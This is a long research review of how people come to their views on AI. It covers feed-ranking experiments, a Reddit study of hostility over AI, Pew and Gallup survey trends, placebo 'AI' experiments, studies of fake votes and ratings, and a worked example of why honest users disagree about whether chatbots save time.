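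One experiment did shift people's dislike of the other side. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered posts in volunteers' X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved them up for some of the 1,256 volunteers and down for others. Seeing less of this material warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount.

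Two points is a small shift, though Piccardi's team compare it to about three years of change in American opinion. The result may be consistent with Meta's, because replacing a whole feed with a chronological one removes some hostile posts, adds some unreliable ones and changes many other things at once, and the effects may cancel out. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts, so a small effect was more likely to show.

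None of these experiments asked people about AI. Dislike of a political party is old and deeply rooted, and seven weeks or three months is little time to change it. Opinions of a new chatbot may be easier to change, as views on current events were in Gauthier's experiment. But they may also be harder to change than those views, because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, while very few people can check for themselves whether a criminal investigation is fair.

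Feeds may affect what people think others believe more readily than what they believe themselves. On Bluesky, users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party than users of the chronological feed did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, apparently because they saw so many insults.

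## Is the public as divided over AI as the online debate suggests?

Surveys that choose people at random show less polarisation over AI than online arguments do, which can make it seem that half the world loves AI and the other half wants it gone. In the United States, which has the most detailed data, about half of adults are mostly worried about AI, more than a third are as excited as they are worried, and fewer than one in ten are mostly excited.

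### The fight on Reddit

Reddit is a collection of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and moderators. Several are devoted to the dispute over AI. People on r/antiai oppose it, people on r/DefendingAIArt defend pictures made with it, and the two sides argue on r/aiwars. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits about AI, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026.

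The team began with 74 candidate forums and read each one's name, description and 20 random posts. It kept 21 whose purpose was to support, oppose or debate AI: 15 against it, four for it and two mixed. If a forum's name and description left its purpose unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about the conflict over AI. For comparison, the team added four large general forums, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

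Three researchers then read a sample of 766 posts. They marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and they noted whom or what it attacked. Harsh criticism of a company or its chatbot did not count unless it became insulting. They tested eight language models on the same sample and used GPT-5.4-mini, whose labels matched theirs best, to label the rest. Of the posts it flagged in the sample, the researchers had marked 73% as toxic, and it missed about a fifth of the posts they had marked.

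By this measure, 30.0% of posts in the 21 conflict forums were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in the forums that support AI and 29.1% in those that oppose it, but individual forums vary so much that this gap may be due to chance.

The targets of toxic posts also differ between forums. In the general forums, two-thirds of toxic posts attacked AI systems or the companies behind them. In the pro-AI forums, 67% attacked people who oppose AI, whom one post called "clueless fools". In the anti-AI forums, 46.5% attacked people who support or use AI. Toxic posts in some of the smaller anti-AI forums, such as r/clankers (named after an insult for robots), mostly attack the technology. In the larger ones, they mostly attack people on the other side, a pattern known as affective polarisation.

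The conflict forums have grown quickly, from 124 usable posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, but the share of toxic posts has stayed between 27% and 35% every month since the start of 2024. In March 2025, when OpenAI's new image generator set off an argument over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts rose by 141% and the toxic share hardly changed.

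These forums can't show how angry the public is, because Zhang's team chose them for being about the conflict. The general forums, which contain more than four times as many posts, are much calmer, though their members are also unusually interested in AI. The researchers labelled only the text of posts, not the comments, where most of the arguing on Reddit happens. They also dropped deleted posts and those with almost no text, which left 335,647, a little over a third of the total. Image-based forums lost the most, including r/FacebookAIslop, which lost 84% of its posts.

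The study also has little to do with how useful AI is. A single art forum, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts that the team labelled, and two of the three largest anti-AI forums are also about art. People there argue about whether AI pictures are theft and whether they count as art, so an accountant would learn almost nothing from either side about whether a chatbot can reconcile invoices.

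### Who joins the conversation, and when

On Bluesky, users can publish "starter packs", lists of accounts they recommend to newcomers. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, used these lists to sort people into groups and followed their posts from January 2025 to August 2026. The groups included 588 anti-AI activists, 349 pro-AI activists, 2,398 artists who reject AI and 277 artists who use it. The group sizes don't measure how common each view is, because they depend on which lists people made and which ones the researchers found.

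Across these groups and eleven academic ones, posts about particular AI models mostly came in short bursts around a launch or a scandal. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 caused the highest peak, but interest then fell and stayed low. Posts about Claude, by contrast, rose in early 2026, before either of the Claude events the researchers were tracking, and remained high.

Huynh's team then modelled the DeepSeek burst as an epidemic, in which a person could "catch" the subject from accounts they followed or start posting in direct response to the news. The groups that responded most strongly to the news were not always those in which the subject spread most easily from member to member. The team counted any post containing the word "deepseek", whether it was praise or mockery, so it measured attention rather than disagreement. Still, the bursts mean that people see most of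 the talk about a model in the weeks when its makers are promoting it or its critics are angriest, and far less in the months when users find out whether it helps them.

Something similar happened on a larger scale when ChatGPT appeared. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million tweets about it, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries during its first two months. They used a language model to classify each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT. Even on Twitter, about 51% of the tweets were neutral, while 31% were positive and 18% negative.

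The researchers also estimated users' occupations from their profiles. People whose jobs need a lot of mathematics were more positive than others, and people whose jobs need a lot of writing were less positive. Programmers tended to join the conversation early and writers late. In December 2022, many writers, editors and art directors reacted angrily to a widely shared tweet by a man who had published a children's book he made with AI tools.

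The conversation grew more critical over these two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that this happened mainly because the people who joined later were more sceptical, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Suppose 100 programmers tweet about ChatGPT and 60 of them like it. A month later 100 novelists join in, and 20 of them like it. Approval falls from 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind.

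The evidence that later users were less enthusiastic about AI is good. The evidence that early users kept their opinions is weaker, because the analysis comparing the two groups gives each person a single average score, which would hide any change in that person's opinion. A count of posts cannot separate a change in opinion from a change in who is posting, but surveys can if they choose people in the same way each time.

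### What happens when researchers ask everybody

The best surveys of public opinion use probability samples, in which researchers pick people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses. Many cheaper polls let anyone sign up. Roser left those out of his comparison of five American surveys, and to show why, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

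Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost every year whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the full record, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks down the answers by age.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
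|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the change came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. Pew had worded its 2021 question slightly differently, but it used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023, so the wording can't explain the jump. The national figure has barely moved since then.

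Since 2023 the share of under-30s who are mainly concerned about AI has risen by 13 percentage points, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12. Over the same period, the gap between the most and least worried age groups has narrowed from 19 points to 12.

American opinion on AI has moved towards worry, mostly in a single jump, rather than splitting into two camps. A split would shrink the middle and enlarge both ends, but excitement has halved since 2021 and the middle group has stayed at between 36% and 38% since 2023. Strong feelings are also mostly negative, with 17% of Americans calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good in an Ipsos poll that Roser cites.

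How divided the public looks also depends on which answers a poll offers. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite, which looks much more like two camps. The share of worried people is close to Pew's, but the share of positive people is nearly four times as large. The questions differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that many people who would choose "equally both" pick the positive answer if that option is missing. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a similar pattern in seven cases where people might discover that AI was involved. All seven drew more negative than positive reactions, but many people took neither side.

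Surveys later in 2026 suggest that the public has become even more negative about AI. In an October poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Park's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (2026) reports that this worry has grown and that more people expect AI to harm the environment and schools, mainly because of shifts among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40%, but that only returns Gallup's figure to its 2023 level.

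Few people want to get rid of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it. They hoped it would help science but worried about jobs.

Most people also don't think the subject is overblown. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, said that 21% of the public thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it is. Another 36% thought people were making it a smaller deal than it is, and 36% thought it was described about right. Yam had expected more people to be tired of the subject. These answers don't show that the public finds AI useful, since someone who expects to lose his job to it could also say that people aren't making enough of it. But the view that AI is mostly hype, which is common online, seems to be a minority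 one. Of Morris's four stories, worried Americans are generally closer to doom than to denial.

### Using it without approving of it

Approval of AI does not seem to follow its usefulness, since concern has not fallen as chatbots have spread. Pew found that 18% of adults used ChatGPT in 2023 and 44% in 2026, though part of the rise may come from a change in the question. The share who were mainly concerned about AI was 52% in both years.

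Chatbot users generally think that chatbots help them. Gottfried and colleagues report that 24% of American adults use one daily and 38% of employed adults use one for work. Of all adults, 30% say chatbots help their productivity, 5% say chatbots hurt it and 14% say neither. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users think chatbots make them more productive. Fewer adults (21%) say chatbots help their creativity, and more (11%) say chatbots hurt it. Slightly more people think chatbots hurt their relationships than think chatbots improve them.

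In the same survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Even if all of that 16% also said chatbots make them more productive, at least 14% of adults reported a productivity gain without expecting AI to be good for society. That is nearly half of those who reported a gain. People were less pessimistic about their own lives than about society, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

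The mismatch between using AI and expecting it to do good is clearest among young people. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, and according to Pew most people under 30 use chatbots. Yet 48% of under-30s expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over. Familiarity with a technology doesn't always bring pessimism. Yam told Wiblin that in 1999, when roughly 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% liked having access to so much information. She warned that the comparison is loose, partly because people chose to go online, whereas they often encounter AI without choosing to or even noticing.

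These comparisons are between years and between age groups, so they don't prove that using AI makes people like it less. Within any age group, users may well be more positive than non-users. A student may also use a chatbot to keep up with classmates who use one, while wishing that none of them had it.

Users may also overstate how much AI improves their productivity. *How do people think AI works?* analyses a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025, in which only 51% understood that chatbots can make things up. Users were no better informed (49%) than non-users (52%), and 44% of regular users thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. People who believe that have little reason to check answers, so they may count the time they saved but never discover the errors.

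### What people mean by "AI"

A single survey question about AI also covers very different things. Luccioni and LaCroix note that posters at protests against AI show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. They argue that the word has no single, well-defined meaning, so complaints about one system often turn into complaints about all of them. Similarly, two people who tell a survey they are "concerned" about AI may have different worries, such as their children's homework and missiles.

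Opinions vary more when researchers ask about specific tasks. Wiblin cites Pew findings that about 70% of Americans are happy for AI to search for financial crimes, but 73% want it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% don't want it to judge whether two people could fall in love. Yam added that about three-quarters would let AI help them with everyday tasks.

People are similarly divided over AI in medicine, though one patient could hold all of the following views without contradiction. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans are broadly willing to let AI handle administrative and even medical tasks if a person checks its work. They are most open to it translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. But 60% are uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and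 treatment, twice as many as are comfortable. Americans are split over whether AI would make patients healthier. About half expect it to damage the relationship between patient and doctor, and about three in ten think it could make care easier to get.

Opinions of AI's ability are also less extreme than the online debate suggests. Fewer people now tell Gallup that AI is worse than humans at driving or giving medical advice, but the shift has been to "about as well", not "better". The share who think AI does better than people has grown for only one task, helping students with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%.

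### Parties and countries

Concern about AI is unusually bipartisan for an American political issue, though a gap has begun to open. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned, and only about one in ten in either party was mainly excited. The parties differ more on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so its exact numbers are less reliable than Pew's.

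Some of this gap probably reflects opinions of politicians. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well. By 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way. People were more likely judging the government than changing their minds about the technology. But distrust of AI companies has also become partisan. The parties were level in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted that the companies would act responsibly.

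If this continues, people could start taking their opinions on AI from their party. For now, supporters of the two parties differ in how worried they are, but most in both distrust the companies. None of these questions measures whether people dislike those who disagree with them about AI, so the hostility on Reddit may or may not exist offline.

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, a summary of five years of Pew surveys. Rauchfleisch's team also found that, in the tweets about ChatGPT, users in more individualistic countries were more negative. On a standard index that scores countries for individualism from roughly 0 to 100, a score 50 points higher went with about 35% higher odds that a tweet was negative rather than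 neutral. The researchers suggest that people in such countries may see ChatGPT as a threat to their own autonomy, creativity or job. That explanation is a guess, and Twitter users in late 2022 were not a representative sample of any nation. But most of the influential posts, polls and studies about AI are in English and many are American, so a reader could easily mistake American attitudes for global ones.

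### Experts and everyone else

The clearest division Pew has found is between the public and people who work on AI. Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 ordinary adults, and Yam told Wiblin that the difference was "night and day". Among the public, 56% were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. About half of the experts (51%) were willing to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

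The two groups differ even about how common AI is. Nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with it several times a day or more, but only 27% of Americans said they do. The truth is probably somewhere in between. People often meet AI without recognising it, for instance when software filters their email. But the experts may also be generalising from their friends and colleagues, who use AI much more than most people. Wiblin, who uses AI for hours a day, admits that he and almost everyone he discusses it with are insiders who had lost touch with public opinion.

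Experts know much more than the public about what AI can do, but that doesn't make them better judges of how useful it is to a care worker or a bus driver. Most have never done those jobs, and many earn their living from AI's success. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years has risen from 64% to 71% since 2024. That rise may reflect what people have seen at work, what they have read or both, so it isn't a measure of AI's effect on jobs.

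## Do hype, warnings and fake popularity change how useful people think AI is?

A survey can show that people have grown more worried about AI, but not whether this comes from what they have read or from what they have seen the technology do. In an experiment, researchers can choose at random who reads a message, then attribute any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, to that message. Few experiments have measured how useful people think AI is. Most measure related beliefs, such as how powerful people think AI is or how well they expect to do a task with its help.

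### Human-sounding words and frightening ones

Many critics think words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination" mislead people by making AI sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or the recommendation systems that choose what Netflix and Amazon show people.

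The researchers wrote two versions of each set. In one article, for example, they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-sounding version, and that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

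The wording made no substantial difference. Across both subjects, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which compared AI with teachers. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence was weaker and favoured "no effect" on only seven measures. Hou's team measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one.

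This null result makes a large immediate effect very unlikely. About 360 people read each kind of wording, so by a rough calculation the experiment would usually have detected a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation. With a gap that size, the typical reader of one version would score above about 58% of the readers of the other. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect, which might still matter if millions of people read such articles every week. Participants had also heard talk of "thinking" machines for years, so one more article may have changed little.

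We can learn even less about hype from this result, because both versions made the same claims. Even the plain one described the models as a "runaway success". A company could stop saying its software "understands" invoices and still exaggerate how many it processes correctly.

Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. Hou's team compared these readers' answers only with those they had given earlier. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the drop in faith. The evidence of a change in views about society was nearly 4,000 times stronger.

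*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is a better test of whether warnings make AI look more powerful, as people who call them marketing suppose. In three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, some people saw five headlines about AI catastrophes, some saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and some saw none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably raise ratings of its capability to cause everyday harms such as bias and misinformation.

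Frightening headlines made AI seem more dangerous but not clearly more capable in general. This weakens the claim that warnings sell chatbots but doesn't refute it. Hoes and Gilardi chart how each group rated AI's benefits, but the effects they discuss in the article concern only its risks.

### Help that wasn't there

People also bring expectations to the products they try. Several teams have tested the effect of those expectations with a placebo, telling people that an AI is helping them when no AI is running.

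Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, gave 64 people the simple task of identifying a letter that flashed on a screen. For half the trials, the researchers said an AI was adjusting the pace to the person's stress, which it supposedly measured through electrodes on the fingers. They told some participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and others that it was unreliable and had made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with it than without it.

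von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried something closer to a real product. Some companies sell "AI" mice that are ordinary mice with a button for opening a chatbot. The researchers had 28 students click on targets with the same office mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, one with predictive AI, and one that used AI to read their heart rate and sweat. They even staged a small set-up error to make the AI more believable. The table gives the figures for the predictive version.

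| Experiment and measure | Without "AI" | With sham AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kloft: correct answers people estimated, out of 200 | 130 | 142 |
| Kloft: answers actually correct | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Kloft: average reaction time | 611 ms | 604 ms |
| von Felten: expected performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| von Felten: missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| von Felten: perceived workload, from 0 to 100 | 39.2 | 37.6 |

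People expected far more improvement than they got. Kloft's participants were slightly faster and more accurate with the sham AI, but practice helped them much more, making them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session. In von Felten's study, chance could explain all the differences in clicking performance and workload.

Kloft and colleagues conclude that people expect AI to help even when told it won't. Their follow-up, in which 90 people read the negative description online, weakens that conclusion a little. Participants who had to prove they understood the description still expected to do better overall, but by less, and they no longer expected more correct answers. Some of the optimism therefore came from people who hadn't understood the description.

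Trying the product also reduced expectations. Before the letter task, Kloft's participants rated their likely speed with the AI at 62 on a scale where 50 meant no difference. Afterwards they put it at 55. They were close to neutral on whether the AI had made them more efficient, but they agreed that it had a lot of potential for future development, even though the AI didn't exist.

People who expect AI to help them sometimes still believe it did after finishing the task. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two word-puzzle experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Participants who believed an AI was helping them still thought afterwards that they had done better. In von Felten's interviews, most students also said they had noticed the AI's help and called the mouse "smoother" or "faster", although their questionnaires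 showed no improvement.

These are small studies of short, artificial tasks, and von Felten's 28 students were too few to reveal a modest effect. Asking people how an "AI" mouse will compare with a plain one also encourages the answer "better". But the pattern suggests that hype affects people most before they use a product, which is when they decide whether to buy it. People clicking on targets see their mistakes immediately, whereas a lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may not discover an omission for months, so the inflated expectation could last longer.

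### What using it teaches people

Using AI can also make sceptics more positive about it. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, a 2026 study of people learning a second language, 60% of participants began sceptical or unsure about AI. After practising conversation with it, 82% agreed that it can be useful for speaking practice, but only 35% said they had learned new vocabulary. The number of the AI's words that learners picked up did not predict their satisfaction, so their opinion of the tool was not a good guide to what they had learned from it.

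In Denmark, using ChatGPT seems to have made little difference to what people thought it could do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 people in 11 occupations, including teaching, accountancy and software development, about a year after ChatGPT's release. On average, workers who had used it thought it could halve the time they needed for 32.6% of their tasks, compared with 30.6% for workers who hadn't. Most workers said they were uncertain about the time savings, and the comparison can't show where their beliefs came from.

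Humlum and Vestergaard then told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs, and the change was still there two weeks later, but they did not use ChatGPT more than before. Of the workers who did not plan to use it for tasks it could speed up, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employers restricted it. Publicity may therefore change how useful people say AI is without changing how much they use it.

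### One false vote

Unlike a sales claim, fake popularity gives readers no reason to admire something except that others apparently do. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested its effect on a news site where readers vote on one another's comments. Over five months, they gave a random selection of 101,281 comments a false up or down vote and left the rest alone.

A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. False downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but corrections by other readers cancelled these out. In his own account, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) attributes at least part of the effect to changes of opinion. The false votes drew more voters, with little sign that they drew only the enthusiastic ones.

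According to MIT News, readers followed the false upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics or information technology. Nobody has established why. If the pattern holds elsewhere, fake approval may sway opinions about AI and society more than judgments of a coding tool.

A vote can also change which items people see. *Good Question!*, a 2026 paper about votes on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, describes the Music Lab experiments, in which listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. Small early differences in popularity grew far larger than the songs' quality would predict. Approval doesn't always build on itself, though. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used accounts that looked like people or bots to give awards to Reddit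 users, and the awards made the recipients no more active or influential.

How long a fake rating matters depends on how later users respond to it. In a mathematical model, Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, let each user's rating be a mixture of her private opinion, r, and the average she sees on the screen. The weight she gives that average is λ, between 0 and 1. If λ doesn't depend on the average itself, the displayed rating settles at

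μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − E[λ])

where μ is the average of everyone's private opinions, E[λ] is the average weight, and Cov(λ, r) is positive if the people who like the product are also the ones most easily swayed.

Suppose half of an AI tool's users privately think it deserves four stars and ignore the displayed average when they rate it. The other half think it deserves two, but move halfway towards the displayed average. The users' private ratings average 3, Cov(λ, r) is −0.25 and E[λ] is 0.25, so the displayed rating settles at about 3.3, because only the critics adjust their ratings. A burst of fake five-star ratings at launch would not change that figure in the long run, since genuine ratings would gradually dilute the fake ones.

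Fake ratings can have a permanent effect if people give more weight to the average rating the further it is from their own experience. A product that divides opinion may then settle at either of two very different ratings, depending on who rated it first. New users of AI could easily behave this way. For example, someone whose chatbot keeps failing but who sees only praise from others may decide that she is using it badly.

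The nearest real case involving AI products comes from GitHub, where programmers share software and give stars to projects they like. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) reports that most fake stars promoted short-lived malicious software, and that AI projects were among the main recipients of the rest. The fake stars helped a project win attention for less than two months and then became a liability, as the model predicts when later users judge for themselves. The early attention may still last long enough to impress an investor.

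### Hostile comments and Russian tweets

Comments contain arguments, so they might persuade people in ways that votes can't. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) placed two real comments under posts by an American racial justice organisation and showed the posts to about a million Facebook users. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by roughly 43%, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made readers' attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

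Here the negative messages caused the effect, whereas on the news site the false downvotes cancelled out. One likely reason is that the news site's readers could correct a downvote with a click, while Donati and Song hid new comments on Facebook, so nobody could answer the critics. Another may be that the supportive comments only repeated the post. A few hostile comments under an advert for an AI tool might similarly put off customers, though the Facebook study was about racial justice, a very different subject.

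The best evidence on whether fake accounts persuade people comes from the 2016 American election, when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts posing as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Twitter users before and during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023).

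1% of these users received 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who already tended to favour Donald Trump, received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's views, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a link larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the study was not an experiment, other factors could have hidden a real effect. It also covers only one platform, and its estimates depend heavily on the few people who saw most of the posts.

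A single false vote influenced people whereas thousands of Russian posts apparently did not, largely because people saw the vote before they had formed an opinion. A new comment has no reputation, its score is visible to every reader, and voting takes little effort. The Russian posts were scattered among hundreds of others and were about candidates whom most voters had already judged. The two studies also measured different things, since voting up a stranger's comment is a much smaller step than changing your mind about immigration.

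A newly released chatbot is more like the new comment, so fake reviews and downloads could help it in its first weeks. A person's opinion of AI in general, formed over years of news stories and perhaps daily use, is more like a political view. The fake profiles that praised DeepSeek were promoting a new chatbot, so they had a better chance of persuading people than if they had praised AI in general, but nobody has measured whether they persuaded anyone.

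### Messages written by AI

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans to test AI-generated messages about policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages shifted views by almost 10 points, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). Labelling them as written by AI or by a human expert did not change their effect, although most participants believed the labels.

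This seems to conflict with the Russian result, perhaps because Gallegos's participants were shown the messages as part of a study and few people have firm opinions about paying student athletes. Producing persuasive text cheaply doesn't get people to read it, and the Chinese data-centre bots failed because hardly anybody read their posts. The experiment also didn't ask about the usefulness of a product, which readers can often check for themselves.

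### Employers, and what nobody has tried

Employers' opinions of AI matter more than most people's because an employer can buy it for thousands of workers at once. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that when researchers told German tax advisers how much of their work software could automate, plans to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points. The firms' job advertisements did not change over the following months.

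Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed a large group of German firms for longer. He gave randomly selected firms information about documented productivity gains from AI, and they raised their estimates of its potential. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had the authority to decide.

Warnings can make managers less willing to adopt AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 2,000 British and American managers. Those who watched a video about AI displacing workers became 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it. This may not mean they thought AI was less useful, since a manager may dislike AI because they think it works well.

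Hype has not convinced most firms that all their rivals already use AI. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 3,000 Italian firms and found that most substantially underestimated how many competitors had adopted AI or robots. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2026) found the same about competitors' AI investment among 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries.

All these employers received real evidence, so the experiments show that managers respond to information but do not show that they fall for exaggeration. None of the researchers gave some buyers an inflated sales claim and others an accurate one, then compared how many in each group bought the product and were still paying a year later.

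Another gap in the research is the effect of long exposure. Hou's participants read for less than an hour, and even Humlum and Vestergaard followed their workers for only two weeks. Zhou and colleagues found that coverage of AI in health was mostly positive for two years, but they did not test how it affected readers. None of these experiments showed people a sponsored influencer's video about using AI to stay organised, then asked them months later whether they had tried it and whether it had helped. Companies that advertise AI tools probably have some of the answers, because advertisers routinely show different versions of an advert to different people, but they have little reason to publish the results.

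## Why do honest users disagree about whether AI works?

Hype can raise people's expectations of a product before they try it, and one false vote can nudge the next voter. But honest people who had tried AI would disagree about it, sometimes sharply, even without adverts, bots or ranked feeds, because their gains depend on the task, the model, the date and their own skill.

### One tool, two verdicts

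Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. A chatbot produces a usable draft half the time, and when it fails, the user writes the report from scratch. Ann needs 15 minutes to instruct the chatbot and check its draft. Her colleague Ben needs 35, because the figures in his reports come from a dozen files.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time to instruct and check | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |
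| If the draft is good | saves 45 minutes | saves 25 minutes |
| If the draft is bad | loses 15 minutes | loses 35 minutes |
| Average time per report | 45 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average result | saves 15 minutes | loses 5 minutes |

Ann says the chatbot works and Ben says it doesn't, and both are right. If a task takes H minutes by hand, the AI succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking its work take c minutes, the average time with AI is c + (1 − p)H. So AI saves time only if c is less than pH, which is 30 minutes here.

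A few tries may not reveal that average. If 1,000 people exactly like Ann each tried the chatbot three times, about 125 would see only good drafts and another 125 only bad ones.

Honest users can value the same AI tool differently because they happen to see different numbers of failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, choosing at random whether each person saw one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 21 cents for those who had seen five.

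The people who saw more failures thought slightly less of the tool. If participants had expected the success rates they had just seen, a try would have been worth about 25 cents to those who saw more failures and 45 cents to those who saw fewer. Perhaps participants doubted their own ability to write the instructions, or had already made up their minds about AI.

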